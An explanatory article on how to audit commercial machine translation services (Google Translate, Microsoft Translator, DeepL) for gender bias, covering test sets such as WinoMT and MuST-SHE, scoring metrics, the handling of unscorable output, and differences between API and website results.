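# Auditing Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and DeepL for gender bias

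## What a gender bias audit of a translation service tests

The English sentence "The doctor is on the phone" does not indicate the doctor's gender. The correct German translation is "Der Arzt ist am Telefon" if the doctor is a man and "Die Ärztin ist am Telefon" if the doctor is a woman. German has no everyday singular noun for a doctor that leaves gender unspecified, so a translator has to add a fact that the original does not contain.

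A translation service is a company's machine translation product, available through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets programs send text and receive translations). A gender bias audit tests such a product from the outside, without access to the model or its training data. The auditor sends a set of sentences to one or more services, records whether the translations use masculine or feminine forms for the people mentioned, and looks for systematic differences.

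The difficulty starts with differences in how languages mark gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish express gender only in a few word pairs, like sister and brother. English has those pairs and also "he" and "she". In grammatical-gender languages such as German, Italian and Spanish, most nouns for people take a masculine or feminine form, and articles and adjectives have to agree with them. "She is a good friend" has no gender marking in Turkish ("O iyi bir arkadaş"), one gendered word in English and four in Spanish ("Ella es una buena amiga"). When the target language marks gender more than the source does, a human or machine translator has to choose a gender. For example, Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, so translators into five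 grammatical-gender languages each had to make the cook a man or a woman.

### Ambiguous and unambiguous input

"I am a doctor" is ambiguous because it does not give the speaker's gender, so a German translation can use either the masculine "Arzt" or the feminine "Ärztin". If a service returns the masculine form for 95 of 100 such sentences, each of those 95 translations is acceptable on its own, and only the pattern can show bias.

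The Finnish sentences "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" use the same gender-neutral pronoun for a doctor and a nurse. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepL and Google Translate translated them as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse" on 20 February 2025.

An unambiguous input contains a cue that makes one gender correct. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" refers to the doctor, so a masculine doctor in the translation is a mistake. It found that four commercial systems were prone to such mistakes in all eight target languages tested. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a housekeeper called "he" in the English sentence becomes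 the feminine "la governante" in Italian.

The two kinds of input are less distinct than the definitions suggest. In Stanovsky and colleagues' sentence, "her" could conceivably refer to a woman the sentence doesn't otherwise mention, and Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues note that sentences built this way allow more than one reading. An auditor who scores their translations as right or wrong is relying on the reading most people would take.

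### What auditors mean by bias

In audits, "bias" can refer to three different findings. The first is the masculine default, the tendency to produce masculine forms when the source does not call for them. The second is lower accuracy for women, which an auditor can measure only when the source makes the person's gender clear, because otherwise there is no correct answer. The third is reliance on occupational stereotypes, such as translating doctors as men and nurses as women regardless of the gender cues in the sentence.

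A translation service can default to the masculine without stereotyping occupations, or the reverse. Suppose two services translate four unambiguous sentences, about a male doctor, a female doctor, a male nurse and a female nurse. One always uses the masculine, while the other always makes doctors masculine and nurses feminine.

| | Always masculine | Always follows the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
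| Male doctor | right | right |
| Female doctor | wrong | wrong |
| Male nurse | right | wrong |
| Female nurse | wrong | right |
| Accuracy for men / for women | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Accuracy with / against the stereotype | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% |

Both services are wrong half the time, but an audit that compared only men with women would find no bias in the second, and one that compared only stereotypical with counter-stereotypical sentences would find none in the first. Real services show both patterns, so a single "bias score" means little until the auditor explains how the test sentences and scoring produced it.

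The three findings also correspond to different harms. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues define a biased system as one that "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. They distinguish under-representation (women disappear from the text), stereotyping (women appear, but in the less prestigious jobs) and poorer quality of service, as when a woman translates her own biography and then has to spend time correcting the masculine forms.

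A masculine default is hard to defend when translating "I am a doctor", where the speaker is one particular person. It is easier to defend in a notice addressed to "any doctor", because many grammatical-gender languages use the masculine generically, so "der Arzt" need not mean a man. Even then, masculine generics can lead readers to picture a man as the normal case, according to psychological research cited by Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues.

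### Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and DeepL

Google Translate began in 2006 as a statistical system, moved to neural networks in 2016 and now uses Google's Gemini models. It covers almost 250 languages. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use Google for translation help each month, and that Google translates about a trillion words a month, including words translated in its search and camera tools.

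Microsoft Translator is a cloud service that Microsoft sells to developers as Azure Translator and builds into many of its own products. According to Microsoft's *Azure Translator Text translation*, the service supports 135 languages and has thousands of business users. In the version Microsoft released in June 2026, customers can choose for each request between a neural translation model and a large language model, the kind of general text generator that runs a chatbot.

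DeepL, founded in 2017 and based in Cologne, sells mainly to businesses. DeepL (2026) reports more than 200,000 business teams and millions of individual users. In November 2025, DeepL added more than 70 languages at once, bringing its total to over 100.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves, in units too different to rank the services by. Changes in technology matter more to an auditor than the size of a service. A test from 2018 or 2020 examined different systems from those that handle requests today, so its scores describe the service as it was on the day of the test.

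### How auditing began

In 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger complained in *Nature* about masculine defaults in translation. When she ran an interview with herself through a commercial system, it repeatedly referred to her as "he", although the text made clear that she was a woman. She also recalled inviting Google and several language-processing experts to a workshop, where they said "We can fix that!" after listening for about 20 minutes.

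Four years later, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) tested complaints of this kind quantitatively in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They took 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, leaving out titles that already carry a gender, such as waiter and waitress. They put each title into a simple sentence of the form "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages whose pronouns do not show gender, including Hungarian, Turkish, Japanese, Swahili and Basque. They then translated the sentences into English with the Google Translate API and counted the pronouns. English is convenient for this because a program can find "he" or "she" far more easily than it can identify the gender of a German noun.

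The English translations had a male pronoun in 58.9% of cases, a female one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%. The remaining 13% or so had no extractable pronoun.

Whether 11.8% is too low depends on what one compares it with. Prates and colleagues did not insist on an even split. They allowed a translation tool to be as unequal as society is, and spoke of bias only if male pronouns exceeded the share of men in the job. Women's share, averaged over the occupations in the US figures, was 35.9%. The categories show where the difference lies:

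| Job category | Women among US workers | Female pronouns | Male pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2% | 11.0% | 58.8% |
| Life, physical and social science | 47.4% | 5.9% | 73.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 8.6% | 61.9% |

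The translations used "he" more often than "she" even for healthcare support, where women hold seven in eight jobs. US employment does not account for this masculine default. Prates and colleagues go further and report no correlation between women's share of a job and the frequency of female pronouns. However, their category figures suggest a loose correlation, since women hold more than half of the jobs in all six categories with the most female pronouns. Stereotypes and the masculine default probably both influenced the translations, with the default having a much stronger effect.

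The 11.8% is hard to compare directly with the employment figure of 35.9%, because it is a share of all translations, including neutral and unreadable ones, while the employment figure divides workers into women and men only. Counting just the translations with "he" or "she" raises the female share to 16.6%, which is still less than half of 35.9%. The average also depends on which languages were tested. Finnish and Hungarian sentences produced a female pronoun about 34% of the time, Malay 3.8% and Japanese never, so a different choice of languages would have given a different average. The Hungarian word the paper uses for a nurse, "ápolónő", ends in the word for "woman", so that example is not gender-neutral and "she" is the correct translation.

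The choice of benchmark remained contested. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), a case study of Google Translate from Hungarian into English, followed up this work using several reference points instead of one. English has a neutral option, so audits could have applied a stricter standard than employment from the start, by testing whether neutral sentences stay neutral. Prates and colleagues themselves call this a valid aim for a translation tool. In their test, Google Translate kept sentences neutral about one time in six. They date the test to April 2018 in one passage and August 2018 in another, and warn that nobody may be able to reproduce it exactly, since Google can change the system at any time.

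### What the output cannot show

Prates and colleagues ended their paper by calling the male default a phenomenon without "a clear justification", and they could not have found one with their method. An auditor of a commercial service sees only the sentences that go in and the translations that come out. From these, the auditor can establish how the service behaves and, by changing one word at a time, which parts of the input alter the translation, but not why the model behaves that way.

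Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues group the many possible causes of gender bias in translation into bias that exists in society and language before anyone builds a system, bias from technical decisions, and bias that emerges in use. One example of the first is a widely used collection of European Parliament speeches in which women utter only 30% of the sentences. But they stress that data alone does not explain why models exaggerate the imbalances they learn from, and that a model's architecture plays a part. Any of these causes could produce the same "der Arzt". When Google announced in December 2018 that it would show two gendered translations for some queries, it said the system had learned from translated examples on the web and had reproduced their biases. This explanation is plausible and comes from people with access to the model, but an outside audit can neither confirm nor refute it.

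The same translation error can have different possible causes. On 11 August 2024, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues had DeepL and Google Translate translate an Italian sentence into German. In it, a male speaker recalls wanting to be "un ballerino sexy", a sexy dancer, since boyhood. Both languages mark a dancer's gender, yet both services returned the feminine "eine sexy Tänzerin". Perhaps the association of "sexy dancer" with women overrode the clear masculine form. Or the masculine form may have been lost by translating through English, where "dancer" has no gender. Prates and colleagues noted in 2018 that Google Translate typically went through English when translating between two other languages. The two causes would need different remedies, but they can't be told apart from the German output alone.

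Labour statistics can help only a little in identifying why a translation is biased. *Gender bias in machine learning* proposes to classify each biased translation by its likely source. It counts a masculine "plumber" as under-representation, because 98% of British plumbers in 2023 were men, and a masculine "professor" as stereotype, because only 56% of university teachers were. The scheme is useful for sorting results but weak as a diagnosis, since a service that used the masculine for every job would produce both translations, and the scheme would assign them different causes.

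### Where the field stands

In a 2025 review, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues examined whether anyone had delivered the quick fix promised at Schiebinger's workshop. In December 2024 they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found 133 papers on gender in machine translation, the earliest from 2016. Of these, 51 proposed a remedy. None had proved clearly better than the rest, and the reviewers doubt that a purely technical solution exists.

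Their counts also show how narrow the evidence is. In 118 of the papers, sentences are translated one at a time, although the cue to a person's gender often appears a sentence or two earlier. English is paired with German, the most studied combination, in 58 papers, with French in 47 and with Spanish in 46. Outside the 25 most common language pairs, no pair appears in more than two papers. Gender is treated as binary in 105 papers. Only 40 involve human evaluation of any kind, and in most of those the evaluators are experts checking output rather than the users affected by the errors. The review covers research on translation models in general, not just audits of commercial services, and it omits Prates and colleagues' paper, published in the journal *Neural Computing and Applications*, because it is limited to one archive.

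By 2024, half of the year's papers dealt with large language models, which Google and Microsoft have since brought into their translation services. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) finds that these models are still prone to gender bias when translating, and argues that the standard tests detect broad disparities but miss much of the detail.

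## Choosing test sentences and scoring the translations

The simplest test is to enter a single word, such as "doctor", and note whether the German translation is "Arzt" or "Ärztin". The noun alone doesn't specify gender, so this test can detect a masculine default or a stereotype but not a mistake. It may also trigger the paired translations that Google Translate's website has shown for some queries since 2018, such as "cugino" and "cugina" for "cousin" in Italian. Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2023), in *Good, but not always Fair*, point out that longer sentences do not produce these pairs.

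A template is a fixed sentence with a slot for one changing word, such as the Hungarian "ő egy orvos" ("he/she is a doctor"). If changing only the occupation changes the pronoun in the translation, the occupation must be responsible. Auditors can also add a second slot, as *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* did with "good", "very good", "bad" and "very bad". It found that the occupation affected the English pronoun more than the adjective did. Template sentences are easy to produce by the thousand, but they all share one grammatical pattern, which a service may handle unusually. In 2020, while that study was in preparation, Google began to show both "he" and "she" for a single Hungarian sentence, but it still chose one pronoun for each sentence when a user entered several together.

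Most templates leave gender ambiguous. Two-person sentences add a pronoun that refers to one of the two people, so the service has to link "she" to the right person to choose the right noun. A single wrong noun might only mean that the service linked the pronoun to the wrong person. Errors are evidence of bias when they fall mostly on women, or mostly on people in jobs that go against the stereotype.

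Natural text contains more varied language than any of these. It describes people as tired, elected or born in Mumbai, as well as doctors and nurses. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, argue that artificial sentences of limited variety can distort the results, and Stanovsky and colleagues concede this about their own test set. But an artificial sentence about a woman can be paired with one about a man that differs only in a pronoun, while natural sentences about women and men differ in many other ways, some of which may make them harder to translate. Someone also has to find and label natural sentences by hand.

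### One sentence through WinoMT

The best-known collection of two-person sentences is WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019. It combines two existing English sets, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168), built to test whether programs link pronouns to the right person. Human readers agree on the link about 95% of the time. Of WinoMT's 3,888 sentences, a little over 1,820 concern a man, about as many concern a woman, and 240 are neutral. The set also has equal numbers of sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them, classified using US employment figures.

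One of the sentences is "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen." Its label identifies the baker as the person to check and gives her gender as female. Women hold most baking jobs in the United States, so the sentence counts as stereotypical. Scoring it takes four steps:

1. **Translate.** In the 2019 test, Google Translate returned the Spanish "Al conserje no le gusta el panadero porque ella siempre desordena la cocina."
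2. **Align.** A program called fast_align works out from the whole batch of translations which words tend to correspond, and links "the baker" to "el panadero".
3. **Read the gender.** A morphological analyser, a program that identifies the grammatical form of a word, classifies "el panadero" as masculine.
4. **Compare.** The label is female and the translation is masculine, so the sentence counts as an error.

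The Spanish pronoun "ella" ("she") is correct, but the method scores only the noun and its article. The sentence would puzzle a Spanish reader because it mentions two men and a "she" who messes up the kitchen.

The third step varies by language. Stanovsky and colleagues used the analyser spaCy for Spanish, French and Italian, and other analysers for German, Hebrew, Russian and Ukrainian. For Arabic, they looked for the ta marbuta, a letter that marks the feminine. No step requires a human translation for comparison, so the method is easy to extend to new services and languages.

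Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, translated part of WinoMT into German to test translation from a source language other than English. The resulting 288 sentences, half about women, mark gender much more clearly than the English ones because a noun like "die Managerin" is itself feminine. Kappl also replaced the US employment figures with German ones and treated a job as stereotypically female if women held more than half of its posts. This rule treats a job that is 51% female the same as one that is 95% female. Words such as "patient" don't name occupations, so only 242 of the 288 sentences count towards the stereotype comparison.

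### How reliable is the automatic reading?

To check their method, Stanovsky and colleagues sampled 100 translations for each system and language and had two native speakers mark the gender of the person in each. The program agreed with the human annotations 87% of the time on average, and more than 85% of the time for every system and language. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often, 90% of the time, and some of their disagreements came from incoherent translations.

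That is good enough for an average over thousands of sentences. It is less reassuring for a particular language or occupation, because the errors are not spread evenly:

- French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel, which hides its gender. In "l'architecte", neither the article nor the noun shows whether the French architect is a man or a woman.
- The Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look identical unless the text includes vowel marks, which it usually does not.
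- Some occupations have only one form. Stanovsky and colleagues give the examples of Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and French "soldat" (soldier), for which they found no feminine, so a translation can look biased when the language offered no alternative.

In other cases the program finds no gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* ran three open language models through WinoMT and got "unknown" for 9.4%, 10.3% and 12.8% of sentences. An "unknown" can mean that the translation is incoherent or leaves the person out, that the aligner picked the wrong word, or that the analyser failed on a valid noun. The study adds that researchers often run the method without examining such cases and rarely report them.

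### A hand-made list of accepted translations

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by not using the general-purpose tools. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Troles and Schmid, 2021) extended WinoBias with gender-stereotyped adjectives and added new sentences with gender-stereotyped verbs, but used only 100 occupations and one target language, German. This small scope made it practical to list the possible translations of each occupation as feminine, masculine, neutral, or wrong or inconclusive. A program then looked up each translated noun, and the researchers decided the unclear cases by hand.

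The researchers checked 1,995 of the classified translations with added adjectives and 618 of those with added verbs, and found no misclassifications. The true error rate is therefore probably about 0.1% or lower, although they were checking their own work.

A list can also record facts about meaning that grammar does not show. DeepL translated "the cleaner" in one test sentence as "die Reinigungskraft", a grammatically feminine noun that means a cleaner of either gender. An analyser that relies on the article would classify it as female, but a list can mark it as neutral. Lists take work to build, since each new language needs its own list and each new occupation its own entry. The approach would not work for natural text, where almost any word might refer to a person.

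### MuST-SHE and natural speech

MuST-SHE, which Bentivogli and colleagues built from TED talks, has 1,062 segments for English to Italian and 1,074 for English to French. They later added Spanish. Each segment, usually a sentence, contains at least one gender-neutral English word that needs a masculine or feminine form in translation. A linguist marked every such form in the human translation and wrote a second version with the genders swapped. For "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", spoken by a woman, the correct Italian version is "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" and the wrong version is "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". A second linguist repeated the work independently. Their swapped translations differed in about 11% of cases, always because of oversights, which the linguists then corrected.

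MuST-SHE's segments fall into two categories. In one, the text contains a gender cue, such as "she" or "mom". In the other, speakers talk about themselves and only the voice, if anything, indicates their gender. MuST-SHE was designed to test whether systems that translate speech directly can use the voice. A text translation service receives no audio, so "I was born in Mumbai" is ambiguous. Such first-person sentences make up 53% of the Italian set and 57% of the French one. An auditor who merges the two categories into one accuracy figure mixes real errors with guesses. Scored separately, the first-person sentences are useful because the "accuracy" for female speakers is the rate at which the service uses the feminine when nothing in the text suggests either gender.

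Scoring starts from the difficulty that a service may choose different words from the human translator. Bentivogli and colleagues originally counted the share of all marked words that appeared in the correct form. One of their systems reached 41.1% for Italian, which looks dreadful. But it had produced the wrong gender for only 17.5% of the words, and the other 41.4% did not appear in either form. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, therefore split the score in two:

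- **Coverage** = marked words that appear in either gender ÷ all marked words
- **Gender accuracy** = marked words that appear in the correct gender ÷ marked words that appear in either gender

By these formulas the same system has a coverage of 58.6% and a gender accuracy of 70.1%.

A translation can be good even if it lacks the gendered word used in the reference. Gaido and colleagues inspected the output of three systems and found that only about a third of the unmatched cases were wrong translations. The rest were fluent but worded differently. For "I was elected", spoken by a woman, two systems wrote "selezionata" where the human translator had "eletta". "Selezionata" is correctly feminine but earns no credit. In other cases, a service chooses wording that doesn't mark gender. Piazzolla and colleagues cite a speaker who says "what I brought". The reference uses a reflexive verb whose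 participle, "portata", has to be feminine, while DeepL wrote "ho portato", which is equally correct Italian and the same for men and women. Such rewordings are especially common with verbs, almost half of which went unmatched in Piazzolla and colleagues' audit of three commercial services.

MuST-SHE also scores every gender-marked word, on average 1.8 per segment, whereas WinoMT gives each sentence one point. "La classica studentessa asiatica" ("the classic Asian student") refers to one woman but contains four marked words. In the output that Gaido and colleagues inspected, a noun and the words attached to it always had the same gender, so choosing the wrong gender for this phrase would lose four points.

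German fits the design less well because speakers can say "Ich bin gut" ("I am good") or "Ich bin gegangen" ("I went") without revealing their gender, whereas Italian marks gender on many such adjectives and participles. *Test Suites Task* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) introduced a German version with 200 segments, of which only 46 are ambiguous first-person sentences. Women speak 23 of those, so each segment changes the result for women by about four percentage points.

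### From counts to scores

Suppose an auditor sends 200 unambiguous sentences to a service, 50 for each combination of a person's gender and a job's stereotype, and gets these invented results:

| Person in the source | Stereotype of the job | Masculine translation | Feminine translation | Unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | male | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Woman | male | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Man | female | 40 | 5 | 5 |
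| Woman | female | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **125** | **55** | **20** |

An unscorable output is a translation from which the scoring method cannot read the person's gender, whether the fault lies with the translation or the method. If it counts as a failure for now, the usual measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct translations ÷ all sentences | 135 ÷ 200 = 67.5% |
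| Precision, masculine | correct masculine translations ÷ all masculine translations | 85 ÷ 125 = 68.0% |
| Recall, masculine | correct masculine translations ÷ all sentences about men | 85 ÷ 100 = 85.0% |
| Precision, feminine | correct feminine translations ÷ all feminine translations | 50 ÷ 55 = 90.9% |
| Recall, feminine | correct feminine translations ÷ all sentences about women | 50 ÷ 100 = 50.0% |
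| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | masculine 75.6%, feminine 64.5% |
| Gender gap, ΔG | masculine F1 − feminine F1 | 11.0 points |
| Stereotype gap, ΔS | accuracy on stereotypical sentences − accuracy on counter-stereotypical sentences | 80.0% − 55.0% = 25.0 points |
| Feminine share | feminine translations ÷ (feminine + masculine translations) | 55 ÷ 180 = 30.6% |

The service gets 85% of the men right and 50% of the women, a gap of 35 points, but ΔG is only 11 because it compares F1 scores. When the service translates a woman as a man, it lowers feminine recall, but it also adds a wrong masculine translation and so lowers masculine precision. Both F1 scores fall, and the gap between them stays small. A reader who takes a ΔG of 11 to mean 11 more errors per hundred women than per hundred men will badly underestimate the problem. A ΔG of zero doesn't indicate a good service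 either, since one that chose genders by tossing a coin would also score about zero. Publishing separate accuracy figures for men and women alongside ΔG avoids both misunderstandings.

Stanovsky and colleagues describe ΔS as a difference in F1 but give no formula, and Kappl noticed that the code they released calculates it from accuracy. Kappl used accuracy, as does the table above. Someone who followed the wording of the 2019 paper might instead average the masculine and feminine F1 within each half of the sentences. For the same translations, this gives 84.0% for the stereotypical half and 54.8% for the other, so ΔS becomes 29.3 points instead of 25.0. This difference is modest, but large enough to be mistaken for a change in the service if two audits use different versions.

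Feminine share is the only measure in the table that also works for ambiguous input. Half of the people in the invented test are women, so a perfect service would score 50% on it, but the auditor has to choose a benchmark for ambiguous input.

### What to do with unscorable output

In the invented example, the service got 135 of the 200 sentences right. Its accuracy is 67.5% if the 20 unscorable translations count as failures, or 75% (135 of 180) if they are excluded.

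A sentence the analyser cannot read can be counted as a failure or excluded, and there are reasonable arguments for both. A garbled sentence is not a correct translation, and excluding it raises the score of a service that fails on hard sentences. But if the analyser could not process "l'architecte", the service did nothing wrong, and counting a failure penalises it for a defect in the test. Exclusion keeps the measure focused on gender, provided the unreadable sentences resemble the readable ones. The audit by Piazzolla and colleagues offers some support for this assumption, since MuST-SHE coverage was similar for masculine and feminine words.

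If two services fail equally often, the choice changes both scores by a similar proportion and leaves their order alone. In that same audit, based on translations from November 2022, the coverage of Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT differed by less than three points within each language. When failure rates differ, the choice can decide which service looks better. Kappl published both versions of the accuracy scores, including these for German to Ukrainian:

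| | Unknowns count as failures | Unknowns excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 46.5% | 66.4% |
| Microsoft Translator | 48.2% | 62.1% |

Microsoft leads in one column and Google in the other. The ratio between the columns implies that the method could not classify about 30% of Google's translations and 22% of Microsoft's. If all the unclassified translations were correct, accuracy would be 76.5% for Google and 70.6% for Microsoft. The possible ranges overlap almost entirely, so the test cannot show which service handled gender better for this language pair. Kappl suspects that fast_align worked poorly on complex German sentences, in which case many translations went unclassified for reasons unrelated to the services.

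Failure rates can differ between systems even with careful scoring. When Troles and Schmid placed stereotypically masculine adjectives before the occupations in July 2020, they used their list to class 2.7% of DeepL's translations as wrong or inconclusive, compared with 13.9% of Google's and 19.1% of Microsoft's. Their formulas for feminine share and correct gender exclude these translations and neutral ones.

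Sometimes it is best to count a translation as correct when it contains none of the expected terms. Savoldi and colleagues ran a second test in 2023, from German into English, that checked whether systems used inclusive terms such as "police officer" or non-inclusive ones such as "policeman". When they excluded translations that contained neither expected term, the system AIRC came seventh of 13. When they penalised only the non-inclusive terms on their list, it came second. They then read all the translations without an expected term and found that most used acceptable alternatives, such as "entrepreneur" for "business person". A ranking based on human judgment put AIRC third and agreed better overall with the more lenient measure. This result depends on English having many neutral words for people and on the systems making few outright errors.

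No scoring rule suits every test, but an auditor can publish the number of correct, wrong-gender, neutral and unscorable translations for each group of sentences. Anyone can then recalculate the scores under a different rule. Checking a sample of the unscorable translations by hand would also show whether the translation service or the scoring method was at fault.

### Newer approaches to annotation

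The methods above assign each noun or word a gender and compare it with a label. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) propose a finer scheme for English and Italian, Contextual Gender Annotation (*ConGA*). The annotator marks each English word for a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and adds a number that identifies the person. In Italian, the annotator marks only words that visibly show gender, and so skips "sensibile" ("sensitive"), which has one form for both genders. The numbers connect each person in the source with every gendered word about them in the translation.

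This reveals some errors that a noun-based method would miss. One model translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice", so the same person changes gender mid-sentence.

The ConGA scheme also counts translating a clearly female person as masculine as an error, and translating an ambiguous person as either masculine or feminine as bias. Rescigno and colleagues applied it to two research models, TowerLLM and mBART, using sentences derived from MuST-SHE. Each model gave a gender to 250 ambiguous people. TowerLLM made 215 masculine and mBART 221. The models differed much more where the source made the person's gender clear, with TowerLLM changing feminine to masculine 8 times and mBART 25 times.

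The summary scores obscure this difference. The feminine F1 is 41.3% for TowerLLM and 36.9% for mBART, which makes the two models look similarly poor. But among the women whose gender was clear in English and visible in Italian, TowerLLM was right in 104 of 112 cases (93%) and mBART in 88 of 113 (78%). The F1 scores are low largely because Italian often drops pronouns and leaves no gendered word to compare, and recall counts each such case as a miss. The raw counts are more informative here, but they rest on one trained linguist's judgment, so there is no measure of how consistently another person would apply the guidelines.

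Labelling translations by hand on this scale is slow, and researchers have been testing how much of the work software can do. *EuroGEST* (2025) automatically labelled sentences in 29 languages as masculine, feminine or neutral. Professional translators agreed with 95.9% of the labels in a sample, and with 94.5% in the languages that mark gender. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) had large language models decide whether a translation was gendered or fully neutral. GPT-4o matched the human labels for 92% of 1,000 translations, ranging from 89% for German and Greek to 96% for Spanish. Qwen 2.5, an open model, matched 85%. This task was easier than the labelling most bias audits need, because the models did not have to identify which person was masculine and which feminine.

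Results for general translation quality are less encouraging. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that models sometimes agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases, below the level researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. It recommends testing a model against human annotators in the specific language pair and type of text before relying on its judgments.

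## Recording which service was tested, by what route and when

A score for "Google Translate" could describe the website, the phone app or the paid API, and these can translate the same sentence differently. TM (2018) reported one such difference in *Translation difference between google cloud translation api and google translate web*, a thread on Google's forum for API customers. For the same line of software instructions, the API returned clumsy French with the words in the wrong order, while the website returned good French.

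The replies offered two explanations. A member of Google's support staff wrote that the API still used an older statistical model by default, while the website was testing a neural one. Another person traced the difference to a setting that made the API treat the text as HTML, the code of a web page. When they sent the sentence again as plain text, the API returned the website's translation. That result favours the second explanation for this sentence, but nobody could have worked that out from the two translations alone. Prates and colleagues collected their translations through the same API that year. If the support reply was right, any request that did not specify a model went to the statistical one rather than the one used on the website.

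A website can also show more than the API returns. Alfred S (2020), in *How can I get both gender specific translations?*, found that Google's website gave a feminine and a masculine Spanish translation of "the public", while the API returned only the masculine "el público" with both models tried. The reply was that the API did not support gender-specific translation. This was in May 2020, two months before Troles and Schmid collected their translations through the vendors' APIs.

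Google says it offers paired translations for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, but not in every part of the product.

### The November 2019 test

*A Case Study of Natural Gender Phenomena in Translation* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest example of a website feature changing a result. In November 2019 the researchers compared translations from English into Italian, French and Spanish by Google Translate, DeepL and Bing Microsoft Translator, Microsoft's public website.

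They entered 136 personality adjectives and 107 professions as single words, taken mostly from websites for learners of English. They also chose 30 common Italian nouns that have one form for both genders, such as "pianista". They put the English equivalent of each noun in the sentence "I am a pianist", because the article "un" or "una" in the Italian translation shows which gender the service used. They then added an adjective to the sentence: beautiful, efficient, intelligent, sad or famous. A native Italian linguist classified the Italian translations by hand, and another professional linguist classified the French and Spanish ones.

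These are the percentages of feminine forms in Italian. The denominator includes neutral translations and errors.

| English input | Google | DeepL | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality adjective alone | 37.3% | 22.8% | 1.5% |
| Profession alone | 35.8% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| "I am a [noun]" | 6.7% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| "I am a beautiful [noun]" | 43.3% | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| "I am a [other adjective] [noun]" | 3.3% | 53.3% | 13.3% |

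Google comes first for single words and last for sentences, mainly because of how Rescigno and colleagues counted translations. For single words, Google's website showed paired feminine and masculine translations, and the researchers counted both. DeepL and Microsoft showed one main translation, sometimes with a list of alternatives underneath. The researchers did not count those lists, because the alternatives could be any kind of synonym and included the other gender only by chance.

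The published percentages make it possible to work out the counts behind them. They fit 106 professions, one fewer than the paper states, and 165 counted forms for Google:

| Italian translation of a profession | Google | DeepL | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine and masculine together | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Feminine only | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Masculine only | 17 | 64 | 64 |
| Neutral | 29 | 30 | 30 |
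| Other, including errors | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Google's website apparently never gave a feminine form without a masculine one, though it sometimes gave a masculine form alone. The adjectives follow the same pattern, with 81 pairs, 4 masculine forms alone and no feminine form alone.

Other counting rules would have produced very different figures. In one passage, Rescigno and colleagues state that they considered only the first output. Google listed the feminine form first, because "feminine" precedes "masculine" alphabetically, so it would have scored 59 of 106, or 55.7%, under that rule. If only the masculine form of each pair had been counted, Google would have scored 0%, below the other two services. An auditor can avoid this choice by recording "both forms" as a separate category, as in the table above.

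The 35.8% is still a fair description of the website. Someone who typed in "surgeon" saw both forms, which is better than seeing only the masculine. But the figure doesn't show which form Google's model would choose if it had to pick one, or what a developer received from the API.

The sentences produced no pairs, so Google gave only one form for each. Of the 30 plain Italian sentences, Google made 2 feminine, Microsoft 3 and DeepL 9. Google therefore trailed Microsoft by only one noun, while DeepL led Microsoft by six. The sentences also used different nouns from the single-word test, so the two tests differed in more than the website's display.

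DeepL also led in French, where it used the feminine for 20.0% of the nouns in plain sentences, compared with 10.0% for Microsoft and 6.7% for Google. In Spanish, all three used it for 3.3%, or one noun in 30. Many of the nouns chosen for Italian also show no gender in a plain Spanish or French sentence ("Soy pianista", "Je suis pianiste"), and between 3% and 30% of the translations into those languages were neutral.

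Adding "beautiful" to a sentence had a much larger effect than changing the service. The slides for *Gender bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and colleagues, 2020) show "I am an efficient translator" translated as "Sono un traduttore efficiente" (masculine) and "I am a beautiful translator" as "Sono una bellissima traduttrice" (feminine). Adding the word raised Google's feminine forms from 6.7% to 80% in French and from 3.3% to 80% in Spanish. In 2018, Google had named "beautiful" as a word its system tended to translate in the feminine. An audit that used only this adjective would have found a strong feminine tendency in the same services that made most plain sentences masculine.

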